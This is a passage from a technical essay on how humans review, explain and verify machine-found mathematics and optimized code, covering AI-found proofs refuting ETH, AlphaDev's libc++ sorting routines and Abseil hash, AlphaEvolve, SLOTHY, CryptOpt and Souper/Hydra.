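By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had both posted proofs of their own. Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that they focused on simplicity instead of the best running time, and he recommends O'Donnell's paper to anyone who wants to understand the result. Any exponent that grows more slowly than n refutes the hypothesis, which makes much of the work of getting the best bound unnecessary.

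A slower algorithm still explains the surprising part of the 3-SAT result, but someone explaining a superoptimized program has less freedom to simplify. The program's length or speed is usually the point, so removing the awkward parts defeats the purpose. For example, explaining Batcher's network doesn't show why Green's works with 60 comparators.

In November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published another proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, says the paper is 18 pages long and quotes its opening, which describes the proof as "elementary and self-contained". Anthropic's paper has 92 references, including several on the octonions, an exotic number system. Mazor and Pass say the main ideas are their own, but they used ChatGPT "extensively to study, learn about the problem, and explore candidate constructions".

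A month is very quick for this kind of simplification. An easier proof of Strassen's seven products took about two years to appear. The comparison slightly favors the newer work, because the hypothesis was famous, many experts set aside other work, and they could question AI systems. But it shows that a much larger object can be quicker to explain than a small one.

### Using the algorithm without opening it up

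Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, asked whether the result could also speed up the simulation of any machine that makes guesses. If such a machine runs for t steps and makes one yes-or-no guess per step, the obvious simulation tries all 2ᵗ sequences of guesses.

The standard way to turn the machine's run into a 3-SAT formula needs about t log t variables. The extra logarithm raises the new algorithm's exponent to about t√log t, which is worse than trying every sequence.

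Strassle and Subercaseaux avoid this by cutting the run into pieces of b steps and translating each piece separately. The formula then needs only about t log b variables. But they have to guess how the machine moves between blocks of memory from one piece to the next, and they solve a separate formula for each of the roughly 2^(t/b) possibilities (up to a constant in the exponent).

Suppose the 3-SAT algorithm reduces the exponent by a factor of s. The total exponent is then roughly

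t/b + (t log b)/s

Choosing b = s gives t(1 + log s)/s, which keeps nearly all of the saving. To recover the missing factor of log s, they use a stronger theorem from the AI papers that handles larger constraints than 3-SAT clauses. This settled a conjecture by Richard Lipton that had been open for years.

The paper appeared on 10 November, two weeks after the announcement. Its basic argument depends only on the speed of the 3-SAT algorithm, so any equally fast algorithm would work just as well. The paper also gives a rule for where else the saving applies, and a reader can follow it without knowing anything about clique sums. Similarly, a compiler developer can use a peephole rule after a solver has checked it.

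The rule has limits too. Computational Complexity points out that the new algorithm gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

### Two weeks on one paper

Some of the other mathematics that AI systems produced that month was much harder to follow. David Harvey, a mathematician at the University of New South Wales, helped discover what was then the fastest known method for multiplying very large whole numbers, published in 2021. The number of steps it takes to multiply n-bit numbers is proportional to n log n, which most experts thought was the best possible. In October 2026 an AI company released a paper with a faster method.

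Harvey may be about the best-placed reader this paper could have had, because the new algorithm builds directly on the 2021 one, which Harvey suspects very few people fully understand. *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026) reports that after two weeks of "very hard work", Harvey understood only a small fraction of the paper on the new algorithm. Harvey soon gave up on reading it and instead spent the time asking Claude Fable 5.1 to explain it and asking follow-up questions.

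This is one of the few cases where an expert recorded how long they spent trying to understand a machine's result. Harvey concluded only that the result was plausible, and didn't know of a Lean proof at the time. The model read the paper in a few minutes and could then answer detailed questions about it. Harvey suggests that the exposition might be perfectly clear to an AI system and that the difficulty lies with human readers.

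The contrast with 3-SAT isn't a fair test of length, because the two cases differ in other ways. Many people worked on the 3-SAT papers at once, and they could weaken the bound and still refute the hypothesis. Harvey worked mainly with one model, on a paper that depends on an older algorithm that very few people have read. He also wanted to understand the machine's own argument, while Mazor and Pass were free to look for another one. Finding a new argument is often easier than following someone else's, but it leaves the original unexplained.

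The number of results is also becoming a problem. The last sentence of the blog post announcing the 3-SAT algorithm begins "Even as we struggle to digest the previous courses" (Aaronson, 2026). Each new result needs the attention of the same few specialists, so a paper can stay unexplained for a long time even if a few weeks of work would be enough to explain it.

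## Production records: how machine-found code passed review and was maintained

The maintainers of a software library have to accept or reject the code people offer them, and then maintain whatever they accept. AlphaDev's sorting routines went through a public review before they entered libc++, the LLVM project's version of the C++ standard library. Most of the reviewers' questions were unrelated to how the routines sort.

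### Eleven weeks of review

In January 2022, nearly a year and a half before DeepMind announced AlphaDev, Marco Gelmi of DeepMind submitted a patch to LLVM titled *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*. It added routines that sort three, four and five numbers without conditional jumps. According to the patch description, reinforcement learning had generated these routines. At least 21 messages about the patch appeared on the project's mailing list between 24 January and 8 April. Gelmi wrote about half of them, and at least nine came from three reviewers, Nikolas Klauser, Arthur O'Dwyer and Louis Dionne.

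On 26 January Klauser (2022) had not yet looked closely at the logic, but asked why the patch covered only integers and why the benchmark results for four numbers were poor. On 1 February Klauser wrote, "I checked the sorting logic now and that part LGTM" (looks good to me). This is the only verdict in the nine reviewers' messages on whether the routines sort correctly. The check took six days at most, and the reading itself probably took a small part of that. We can't tell from one line whether Klauser worked out a correctness argument or just traced a few cases.

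Asked about the poor results for four numbers, Gelmi (2022) explained that they came from benchmarks that sorted the same arrangement over and over, and that the new routine did very well on random input. With repeated input, the processor soon predicts which way each conditional jump will go, so the old code looks faster than it would be in practice. O'Dwyer (2022) was willing to lose some speed on such tiny arrays anyway if large ones got faster.

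### When the new code is slower

Much of the discussion was about when the library should use the new routines. The old code stopped comparing as soon as it knew the order, while the new code always makes the same number of comparisons:

| Numbers | Old code, range | Old code, average on shuffled input | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 to 3 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 to 6 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 to 10 | 7.7 | 9 |

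For plain integers, an extra comparison takes much less time than a wrongly predicted jump. But C++ programmers can give `std::sort`, the library's general sorting function, their own comparison function. One of O'Dwyer's examples sorts a list of index numbers by comparing the records they refer to. If each comparison is slow, the extra ones can take longer than the wrongly predicted jumps did.

Dionne (2022) restated this trade-off "in the most naive way possible" to make sure everyone agreed on it. Ideally, the library would use the new routines only when comparisons are fast, but there is no general way to detect this. Dionne suggested using them only with standard comparison functions such as "less than".

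Klauser had also asked about small compound types such as `optional<int>`, which holds either an integer or nothing. Gelmi found hardly any difference in speed on an Intel processor, but on an ARM processor the new code was about 14% slower for four and five values. Gelmi thought the compiler hadn't produced conditional moves for this type. The C++ source contains no explicit jumps, but the compiler can still add them.

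The final patch uses the new routines only if all of these conditions hold:

- The items are ordinary numbers.
- Each one is no larger than a memory address, which is 8 bytes on most current computers.
- They sit side by side in memory.
- The comparison function is the standard "less than" or "greater than".

Dionne accepted this version on 6 April, calling it a "no-brainer" now that it was more conservative. None of these conditions comes from the instructions AlphaDev found, so someone could fully understand why the routines sort and still use them in the wrong place.

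### A test that never ran the new code

O'Dwyer's most useful question was why an existing test for unnecessary copies of the comparison function still passed, even though the patch made such copies. The test sorted memory addresses, but the new routines accepted only numbers, so the test never ran them. Gelmi rewrote the test to work with other types, and O'Dwyer suggested adding arrays of exactly three, four and five items because those lengths now had their own code.

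Dionne also asked for broader tests of `std::sort`. The new tests check that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. The second check matters for this kind of code because a faulty program can lose a value and still return a sorted list, as the 26-instruction program in DeepMind's supplement does.

In February O'Dwyer proposed putting the patch on hold, partly because of the extensive changes to the test. O'Dwyer also wanted to first finish `ranges::sort`, a newer sorting interface that the library would soon need. The maintainers went ahead anyway, and Klauser committed the patch on 8 April. Many of the other comments were about naming, formatting and the preferred way to write C++ templates.

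Judging from these messages, the reviewers treated the patch much like any other. They could do this because Gelmi had submitted C++ rather than assembly, so a reviewer who didn't know x86 instructions could still read all of it.

### What is left of AlphaDev in the C++

Mankowitz and Michi write that the team translated the routines into C++ to make them more usable for people. Most of the resulting code is conventional. The routine for four numbers is a standard network of five comparators, because AlphaDev found nothing shorter. The machine-found shortcut is in a small function called `__partially_sorted_swap`, which the three-number routine uses once and the five-number routine uses three times.

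Here it is with shorter names, for sorting in ascending order. `r ? a : b` means a if r is true, and b otherwise.

```
r   = z < x
tmp = r ? z : x      smaller of x and z
z   = r ? x : z      larger of x and z
r   = tmp < y
x   = r ? x : y      an ordinary comparator would have tmp here
y   = r ? y : tmp
```

In the fifth line, the function uses the old value of x in place of `tmp`, and this change of one variable name is AlphaDev's only contribution to the function. The change, called the swap move, is safe as long as y and z are already in order.

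Maintainers need the comment above the function, which states the assumption about y and z. Given 3, 2, 1, which breaks the assumption, the function returns 3, 2, 3 and loses the 1. With `tmp` in the fifth line, the function would be two ordinary comparators and would never lose a value. A programmer who "corrected" the line would make the function safer but would add back the instruction that AlphaDev saved.

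The function also looks slow in a way the assembly code doesn't, because O'Dwyer counted about 13 places where it fetches or stores an item through `*`, the C++ operator for following a reference. This doesn't matter for numbers in an ordinary array, where the compiler can keep the values in registers. It could be slow for more complicated containers, so O'Dwyer suggested requiring the items to be stored side by side in memory.

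The need for tidy C++ may also explain why the library has the 43-instruction program for five numbers rather than the 42-instruction one. The shorter program depends on reusing a register. Expressing that in C++ would probably require another special function, and the compiler might not preserve the saving. The team may also have found the shorter program only after submitting the patch.

### Three years in the library

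According to LLVM's change log, developers changed the file containing `std::sort` 25 times between February 2023 and January 2025. Most changes concerned things like formatting, debugging checks and the names of internal macros. The log contains no reports of wrong results from the AlphaDev routines.

A human-designed change to the same function caused more trouble. In March 2022, while the AlphaDev change was still under review, *Modify std::sort* (nilayvaish, 2022) proposed a different way to split large arrays of numbers into smaller and larger values. It made sorting up to 50% faster. But some programs pass `std::sort` a comparison function that contradicts itself, which could make a loop in the new code run past the end of the array. LLVM removed the optimization from version 16, and Dionne then added checks for the problem.

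AlphaDev's routines can't fail in this way because they have no loops and always access the same three, four or five items. They also accept only standard comparison functions, so the only awkward case is the floating-point value NaN ("not a number"), for which every "less than" and "greater than" comparison is false. If the input contains NaN, the output may be out of order, but working through the cases shows that the routines still return exactly the values they received. A reader can check this from the C++ in a few minutes, which suggests that the code is legible.

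The conditions for using the routines needed more attention than the routines themselves. When the project reviewed `ranges::sort` in June 2022, Klauser worried that its comparison function would interfere with the branch-free code (LLVM, 2022). The maintainers later added the newer interface's functions to the list of simple comparison functions.

### A simplification that slipped

In August 2024, *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* (Klauser, 2024) reorganized this part of the library without changing the sequences of comparators. The patch removed the extra functions that chose between the old and new routines. It also replaced the list of approved comparison functions with a general way to mark a function as meaning "less than" or "greater than".

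Dionne reverted the patch in September because of a performance regression. Klauser (2024) restored it on 30 October, explaining that it had slowed down small inputs but also fixed an earlier slowdown for larger ones. The branch-free routines were still in the library in January 2025, nearly three years after the original patch.

The simplification included a small mistake in the machine-found part. Klauser made the three-number routine return whether it had changed the order, as the old routine did. To support this, `__partially_sorted_swap` now stores its two comparisons separately and ends like this:

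```
r1 = z < x
r2 = tmp < y
return (not r1) or (not r2)
```

For the input 1, 2, 3, nothing needs to move, but 3 is not less than 1, so r1 is false and the function reports a change. It reports a change for every valid input, because r1 and r2 can never both be true. If r1 is true, `tmp` is z, and z can't be less than y, so r2 is false. The last line should have been `r1 or (not r2)`.

The likely cause is the direction of the comparison. In the library's ordinary comparator, a true result means the two values are already in order, so "not r" correctly means they had to move. Here the first comparison tests whether z is less than x, so true means they are out of order. A reversed comparison also caused the error in Tunney's translation of DeepMind's listing.

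The array still comes out sorted, so ordinary tests of `std::sort` would pass. Another library function, `nth_element`, uses the returned value to decide whether to check for data that's already in order, so the mistake probably just makes it miss a shortcut. The mistake is minor, and programmers make similar ones in human-written code. But Klauser knew the library well and had approved this logic two years earlier, so the effect of a change was harder to predict here than it looked.

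The simplification also left a comment describing the wrong routine. In the old file, the note "stable, 2-3 compares, 0-2 swaps" described the three-number routine with jumps. It now stands directly above the branch-free routine, which always makes three comparisons and isn't stable, meaning it may not keep equal items in their original order. Equal integers are indistinguishable, so this has no visible effect on them, but a maintainer who relied on the comment would misunderstand how the code works.

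### A hash function with a 53 in it

AlphaDev's other contribution to production code is a hash function, which turns a key such as a name into a number that a program uses to find the matching data quickly. Mankowitz and Michi report that AlphaDev's version was 30% faster for keys of 9 to 16 bytes. Google released it in 2023 in Abseil, its open-source C++ library, and DeepMind estimated that it was running trillions of times a day.

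The code is very short. Let `lo` and `hi` be the first and last eight bytes of the key, which overlap if the key is shorter than 16 bytes. K is a fixed constant, and `state` is the hash of whatever came before. The function does this:

```
lo    = lo rotated right by 53 bits
state = state + K
lo    = lo + state
state = state ^ hi
m     = state * lo        128-bit result
return (upper half of m) ^ (lower half of m)
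```

The previous version used two multiplications. This one uses one multiplication and a rotation, which is a shift in which the bits that fall off one end come back at the other.

A reader can easily trace the hash function line by line but learns little from doing so. The function is obviously correct in the sense that it always returns the same number for the same key and state. It also has to spread different keys evenly, and that requirement has no exact specification. A comment in Abseil credits reinforcement learning, lists the kinds of tests and benchmarks the team used, and notes that a rotation by 53 had most often been useful. It doesn't explain why 53 is better than 52, and as with the seven numbers in the primality test, there may be no reason beyond the results of the search.

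An engineer who reviewed AlphaDev's sorting and hashing work has said that the hash function spread keys well on real workloads and nearly passed a standard set of hash tests. The team thought the function was good enough to try in production and didn't roll it back. The engineer thought AlphaDev had found optimizations that compilers had missed rather than completely new approaches, but called the result incomprehensible to humans.

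One objection to the 53 is that rotating by 53 bits is the same as rotating by 48 and then by 5. Since 48 bits is six bytes, the first step only rearranges the characters of the key. If 53 worked much better than 5, the function would have to be sensitive to where particular characters appear in a key, which could mean that the search had fitted it too closely to the test data. This sensitivity isn't necessarily a flaw, because real keys aren't random and often differ mostly at one end, but the missing explanation of the 53 would have to address it.

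Reading the code also reveals a weakness that random tests would almost never find. If `hi` equals `state` after the addition of K, the exclusive OR gives zero, so the product is zero and every key with that ending gets the same hash. This is very unlikely by chance, and an attacker would need to know the state to cause it. Other hash functions that rely on one multiplication can have the same weakness, so a specialist would know to look for it.

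Accepting code that nobody can explain is much less risky for a hash function than for a sorting routine. A poor hash function makes a program slower, but a hash table still returns the right data because it compares the full keys before returning a match. The maintainers could try the function, measure it and remove it if it did badly.

### STOKE as a source of ideas

One programmer who used STOKE to generate vector code for decoding PNG images found it best to work out what its output did and then write equivalent code by hand in C or Rust. The search gives different answers from run to run, and the programmer thought the output was too hard to maintain to ship directly. STOKE was still useful because it sometimes found tricks the programmer would never have thought of.

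STOKE's documentation describes it as a research prototype that "isn't production ready" and that nobody is actively working on. It also cautions that STOKE can't yet be expected to beat gcc or LLVM at their best settings on an ordinary loop.

The STOKE tutorial shows how much the user still has to understand. The example program counts the 1s in a 64-bit number with a loop, and STOKE replaces the loop with a single `popcnt` instruction, cutting the running time from 1.05 seconds to 0.13. But if the test numbers all fit in 32 bits, STOKE sometimes uses a version of the instruction that ignores the upper half of the register. The user has to anticipate this and include larger numbers, or use the formal checker, which takes longer.

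Rewriting machine-found code by hand makes the maintainer's job easier, but it also hides the machine's part. The new code enters a project as an ordinary human patch, and the public history need not mention a search. A program that nobody could explain might never become a patch. Developers can discard it privately, and companies rarely publish what their internal reviewers rejected.

The public cases are probably easier to read than typical machine-found code, because DeepMind chose which routines to submit and spent time translating them first. We don't know how many other programs failed at some point in this process.

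### AlphaEvolve and readable code

AlphaEvolve, the system that found the 48-product matrix scheme, edits source code directly. Its output is usually in a language that engineers already use, so DeepMind avoided much of the translation work.

The best-known example in production helps Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A job needs both processor time and memory. If a machine runs out of one, whatever remains of the other is stranded because no job can use it. AlphaEvolve found a short scoring function for choosing a machine. Let c be the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The score is

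−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and a higher score is better. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and equal exactly 2 only when c and m are the same. The function therefore prefers machines where the job would use up both resources at the same rate. The first two terms favour machines with more room.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory:

| Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score |
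|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 |
| 4 | 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 |
| 8 | 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |

The third machine wins, and the second comes last despite having the most free memory. An engineer can predict this ranking from the formula. The published code misleadingly calls c and m "residuals", which suggests what is left over, although they are the shares that the job would take.

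DeepMind reported in 2025 that the function had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. The formula shows which machines the function ranks highest, but the 0.7% depends on Google's mix of jobs, so it has to be measured. Google chose this approach over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because, according to DeepMind, the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. This is a rare case where a company gave readability as a reason for choosing one machine-found solution over another. Because the readable code also performed better, we can't tell how much performance Google would have given up for readability.

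AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips by editing the circuit's description in Verilog, a standard language for designing hardware. The chip's designers checked that the circuit still worked, and DeepMind said that using the designers' own language helped build trust. The edit was simple enough that other design tools found the same improvement independently at a later stage.

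A third example was closer to ordinary superoptimization. AlphaEvolve directly edited the low-level code that a compiler had generated for attention, a central operation in language models, and sped up that code by 32%. The compiler's developers never meant people to edit this code. DeepMind tested the new version on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that it was correct for every possible input. DeepMind didn't say how long the experts' check took.

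## Tool experiments: keeping a readable source or a proof beside optimized code

Most programmers trust the compiler and never read the machine code it makes from their C. Some researchers think people could treat superoptimized code the same way. A developer would keep something readable beside the fast program and have a computer check that the two match, so that people need to read only the readable part. Much of this work is on cryptography, where programmers still write a lot of assembly by hand because compilers produce slower code.

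### Clean assembly and a solver

*Fast and Clean* (Abdulrahman, Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes a superoptimizer called SLOTHY. A programmer chooses the instructions and writes them in whatever order is easiest to follow, using names instead of registers. SLOTHY then picks the order and registers that should run fastest on a particular processor, without replacing any instruction with another.

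Their smallest example computes a² + b² for each complex number a + bi in a list. A vector register holds four numbers, so each pass through the loop handles four complex numbers:

```
vld20 {real,imag}, [in]     start loading four numbers
vld21 {real,imag}, [in]!    finish loading them
vmulh tmp, real, real       square the real parts
vmulh out, imag, imag       square the imaginary parts
vhadd out, out, tmp         add the squares and halve
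vstrw out, [out_ptr], #16   store four results
```

This is slow on Arm's Cortex-M55, a small processor that can overlap two vector instructions only if they use different parts of the chip. Here the two loads are next to each other, and so are the two multiplications. SLOTHY's version handles two groups of four numbers, A and B, on each pass:

```
vld20 {q2,q3}, [r1]     next pass: start loading A
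vmulh q6, q5, q5        this pass: square B's imaginary parts
vld21 {q2,q3}, [r1]!    next pass: finish loading A
vhadd q1, q4, q0        this pass: add A's squares
vld20 {q4,q5}, [r1]     next pass: start loading B
vmulh q0, q2, q2        next pass: square A's real parts
vld21 {q4,q5}, [r1]!    next pass: finish loading B
vhadd q2, q6, q7        this pass: add B's squares
vstrw q1, [r0], #16     this pass: store A's results
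vmulh q7, q4, q4        next pass: square B's real parts
vstrw q2, [r0], #16     this pass: store B's results
vmulh q4, q3, q3        next pass: square A's imaginary parts
```

Seven of the twelve instructions do work for the next pass. Register q2 first holds the real parts of the next A and then the results for the current B. A person could work this out from the instructions alone, but it would take much longer than reading the first version. When they announced the paper, Abdulrahman and colleagues called this kind of scheduling "quickly inscrutable".

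The clean version takes 3.25 cycles per complex number, and SLOTHY's takes 1.62. For the related Cortex-M85 processor, SLOTHY produced a different arrangement from the same six lines and cut the time from 3 cycles to 1.5, the theoretical minimum.

SLOTHY finds these arrangements by turning the problem into constraints for a solver. Each instruction has an unknown position in the new program. An instruction that uses a result must come late enough after the one that produces it for the result to be ready. Two values can share a register only if the program has finished with one before it produces the other. The solver looks for the positions and registers that leave the processor idle for the fewest cycles.

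### What an auditor still has to trust

To check the result, SLOTHY draws a graph of each version, with an arrow from every instruction that produces a value to every instruction that uses it. The graphs omit instruction order and registers, so they should be identical. The comparison is quick because the solver's output includes where each instruction went. SLOTHY also prints each instruction's original position in a comment, so a reader can follow the moves by hand.

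The check is useful because the constraints are easy to get wrong. Abdulrahman and colleagues mention that an earlier version of SLOTHY had a mistake in its loop rules that could remove a dependency between instructions.

The check doesn't catch everything, though. An auditor who reads only the clean source also relies on these things:

- SLOTHY's description of each instruction. A multiply-accumulate instruction, for example, adds a product to whatever its destination register already holds. If the description lists that register only as an output, SLOTHY may switch to a register that holds something else. The check uses the same description, so it will accept the mistake.
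- The user's settings. The surrounding code may need a register that the optimized section never mentions, and SLOTHY will overwrite it unless the user has reserved it.
- The treatment of memory. SLOTHY normally ignores values that the code stores in memory and then reads back, and it adjusts some memory offsets outside the graph comparison.
- The check itself, which is part of SLOTHY.

Abdulrahman and colleagues ran into the first two problems a few times. They recommend building an independent checker, and the code they published with *Fast and Clean* includes ordinary tests of the optimized programs.

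Here are some of their results for cryptographic code, in processor cycles. The number theoretic transform (NTT) is a step in Kyber and Dilithium, two schemes that should resist attacks by quantum computers. X25519 is a common method for agreeing on an encryption key.

| Program and processor | Clean source | SLOTHY | Best earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber NTT, Cortex-A55 | 1,914 | 891 | 1,245 |
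| Dilithium NTT, Cortex-A55 | 3,542 | 1,728 | 2,436 |
| Dilithium NTT, Cortex-M55 | 3,602 | 2,037 | 2,017 |
| X25519, Cortex-A55 | 265,739 | 139,752 | 143,849 |

The main loop of X25519 has 958 instructions. The earlier, handwritten version was already very hard to read because its author had interleaved ordinary and vector instructions. Abdulrahman and colleagues separated the two kinds and grouped them into named operations such as `vector_add` and `scalar_mul`. This shortened the loop to about 30 lines, which a reader can compare with the published algorithm step by step. SLOTHY then interleaved the instructions again, and the result was slightly faster than the handwritten code. About a quarter of that gain came from a change in how the program aligns its data in memory.

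The solver couldn't process the loop's 958 instructions at once, so SLOTHY optimized overlapping sections. The loop's length wasn't much of a problem for a reader of the clean source. Abdulrahman and colleagues rated the readability of each version themselves, acknowledging that opinions may differ, and didn't time anyone reading the code.

SLOTHY's approach works well partly because the tool doesn't choose instructions, which leaves the programmer to write the code that is hardest to explain. It could never have found Massalin's four-instruction signum program, for example. If a program needs a trick like that, the programmer has to find it, put it in the clean source and explain it there.

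### Random search with a proof

*CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) gave the search more freedom. It starts from the output of Fiat Cryptography, which generates arithmetic routines for cryptography together with a proof in Coq that they are correct. All the major web browsers use some of Fiat Cryptography's code. CryptOpt randomly orders the steps of a routine and randomly picks a suitable instruction for each. It then changes one choice at a time, runs the old and new versions on the actual processor, and keeps the new one unless it is slower.

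One small example computes Z² + (Y + Z) × X + Z from 64-bit inputs. The result needs two registers, so the program adds the lower halves first and then the upper halves plus the carry. In the first random version, another addition comes between these two and overwrites the carry flag, so the program has to copy the flag into a register and add it back later. When a random change puts the two additions next to each other, the second can use the flag directly. Together with one other change, this cuts the program from 17 instructions to 11.

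These changes should never alter what the program computes, but the proof doesn't rely on that. A separate checker goes through the original routine and the machine code, and gives a number to every distinct value. Suppose the original computes a + b + c, while the machine code first computes b + c and then adds a:

| Expression | What the checker does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | new values | 1, 2, 3 |
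| a + b + c | records the sum of 1, 2 and 3 | 4 |
| b + c | records the sum of 2 and 3 | 5 |
| (b + c) + a | replaces 5 with 2 and 3, sorts them, and finds the sum of 1, 2 and 3 | 4 |

Both programs end with value number 4, so their results are equal. The real checker has more rules of this kind. It also tracks how large each value can get, which lets it recognize carries that must be zero.

Kuepper and colleagues proved in Coq that two programs are equivalent whenever the checker gives their outputs the same numbers. The final theorem connects the mathematical function to the machine code, so readers don't have to understand or trust the random search or the checker's method. They still have to trust Coq, the specification of the function and the model of the x86 instructions. Coq also translates the checker into an ordinary program to run it, and that translation could contain a mistake.

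The theorem assumes that the surrounding program supplies valid memory addresses and enough stack space. It guarantees that the routine computes the right answer, and it also guarantees, for example, that the routine changes no memory except its outputs and its own part of the stack.

### How fast and how large

Kuepper and colleagues tested 18 routines on ten processors. On average, CryptOpt's code ran 1.74 times as fast as gcc's and 1.40 times as fast as code from Clang, LLVM's C compiler, but it was 2% to 3% slower than gcc's on two of the larger routines. The researchers also put CryptOpt's arithmetic into two handwritten OpenSSL programs for Curve25519, the curve behind X25519. One became about 1% faster and the other about 1% slower, so the code found by random search and proved correct ran roughly as fast as the experts' code.

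STOKE ran for more than three days without building any of the same routines from scratch. When it started from compiled code, it produced only one usable result, which was 73% slower than CryptOpt's.

The time CryptOpt's checker needs is one of the few measures of how checking gets harder with size. These figures are averages for multiplication in several number systems:

| Multiplication for | Instructions | Time to check |
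|---|---|---|
| Poly1305 | 73 | 0.07 seconds |
| Curve25519 | 173 | 0.29 seconds |
| P-256 | 206 | 1.07 seconds |
| P-521 | 575 | 3.14 seconds |
| P-384 | 580 | 29.09 seconds |
| SIKEp434 | 968 | 315 seconds |

Checking time increases much faster than code length, but length isn't the only cause. The routines for P-521 and P-384 are almost equally long, but the P-384 routine takes nine times as long to check, probably because it passes many more carries from one addition to the next.

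Five minutes is still very little time for 968 instructions that nobody has to read. A reader would probably learn little from them anyway, because CryptOpt makes 200,000 random changes in each run, and a particular addition may be where it is only because the program ran faster that way in a test.

CryptOpt can change instructions, but like SLOTHY it follows the steps of an algorithm that people already understand, so the optimized code is easy to connect to the readable version. CryptOpt's checker needs only a fairly small set of rules and might well reject a program like STOKE's Montgomery multiplication, which uses a different method from the original. These tools therefore give good evidence that people can safely leave scheduling and register choices unread, but much weaker evidence about programs that use a new idea.

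### Turning one discovery into a rule

Souper finds rewrites that compiler developers hadn't thought of. It picks an instruction that produces an integer, collects the instructions that feed into it, and tries up to several hundred replacements for the group. *Souper* (Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues, 2017) reports that LLVM and Microsoft's C++ compiler both adopted optimizations the tool suggested, but that developers implemented them by hand. Letting Souper make its changes automatically while compiling Clang made Clang about 3 MB, or 4.4%, smaller.

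A single Souper result is usually too specific to put in a compiler, so developers generalize it into a rule by hand. Mukherjee and Regehr consider this step particularly error-prone. LLVM has more than 40,000 lines of C++ for peephole rules. When researchers tested the compiler with random programs in 2011, they found more bugs in that part than in any other.

Their tool, Hydra, automates the work. In their main example, the starting point is a rewrite for 64-bit numbers: if y isn't zero, replace (y − 42) × 2048 with (y − 42) << 11, where `<<` shifts the bits left. This is correct because 2048 is 2¹¹. Hydra generalizes it in six steps:

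| Step | Rewrite | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unnecessary parts | z × 2048 → z << 11 | yes |
| Shrink the numbers to 4 bits | z × 2 → z << 1 | yes |
| Replace the constants with symbols | z × C → z << D | no |
| Find a formula for D | z × C → z << log₂ C | no |
| Find a condition | the same, if C is a power of 2 | yes |
| Remove the 4-bit limit | the same, for numbers of any width | yes |

The first step alone makes the rewrite much more useful, since the original wouldn't apply to (y − 43) × 2048. Shrinking the numbers makes the solver faster, because two 4-bit numbers have only 256 combinations. The condition is necessary because no single shift multiplies by 3, for example.

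The last line is a general rule that a programmer can understand almost at once. Hydra verifies it with a solver-based tool and then turns it into C++ that LLVM can use. A maintainer can read the rule without looking at the programs it will change or the search that led to it.

Hydra generalized 75% of the specific optimizations that LLVM developers had posted to the project's issue tracker. It can't handle floating-point numbers or memory instructions. Liao and colleagues point out that if a rewrite for 32-bit numbers contains the constant 32, Hydra may treat that constant as the bit width, even if the two are unrelated.

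Their own pipeline had a higher success rate than Hydra's 75%, but on a different set of rewrites, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Its language model isn't limited to the short conditions that Hydra can search, and a wrong proposal does little harm because the solver rejects it. *PrediPrune* uses machine learning to discard unpromising candidates before Souper's solver examines them. A bad prediction can make Souper miss an improvement but not accept an incorrect one.

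A compiler could also prove each change while it compiles a program, instead of relying on general rules. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026) tests this with a tool called ODeSSy. On its thorough setting, the median compilation took 3.49 times as long as usual. A faster setting, which gives the solver only 10 milliseconds per query, reduced this to 1.49 times but found only 382 of the 885 proofs. A general rule needs the solver only once, and maintainers can read it.

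Some LLVM developers also want to make the existing rules easier to read. In their April 2026 talk *Toward A More Declarative InstCombine*, Bhat, Stefanesco and colleagues argued that LLVM's main peephole optimizer is largely a list of simple rules hidden in C++, such as replacing X + X with X << 1. Writing them out as rules would make the optimizer easier to verify and maintain.

### Machine-found descriptions of instructions

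A proof about machine code depends on a description of what each instruction does. People usually write these descriptions from the processor's manual. In *Stratified Synthesis* (2016), Heule, Schkufza and colleagues had a computer work out the descriptions for x86 by experiment.

The system starts with a small set of instructions whose formulas it already has. To learn a new one, it runs the instruction on a real processor with many random inputs, then searches for a short sequence of known instructions that gives the same outputs. That sequence becomes the new instruction's description, and the new instruction can then help describe others.

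Suppose the system has to learn `neg`, which computes −x. Flipping the bits and adding 1 gives the right number but the wrong carry flag. The addition sets that flag only when x is zero, and `neg` does the opposite. Subtracting x from zero gives the right number and flags, so the system uses that as its description of `neg`. A person can understand it easily, even though the search was mostly trial and error.

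According to Shape of Code's *Learning a cpu's instruction set* (2018), the system began with 51 instructions and 11 templates and learned formulas for about 1,795 of at most 3,683 instructions. Heule and colleagues compared these with handwritten formulas where those existed. The two disagreed on 58 instructions, and the handwritten formula was wrong each time. The learned formulas were about the same size as the handwritten ones and mostly as precise.

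This is a rare direct comparison of machine-found and human descriptions of the same thing, and the machine-found ones were at least as good. It covers at most about half of the instructions, probably the easier half, because a comparison was possible only where the search succeeded. The search also favoured short sequences of familiar instructions, which would have helped keep the formulas readable.

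A newer project, *sail-x86* (2026), uses a language model to help translate Intel's manual into a formal description. Its developers test the description by comparing individual instructions with real processors and by booting whole operating systems on it. They can't rely on the manual alone, because even its full list of instructions omits several obsolete ones, and it leaves some results undefined. After certain rotations, for example, the overflow flag can differ between an AMD processor and an Intel one.

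### Requirements outside the proof

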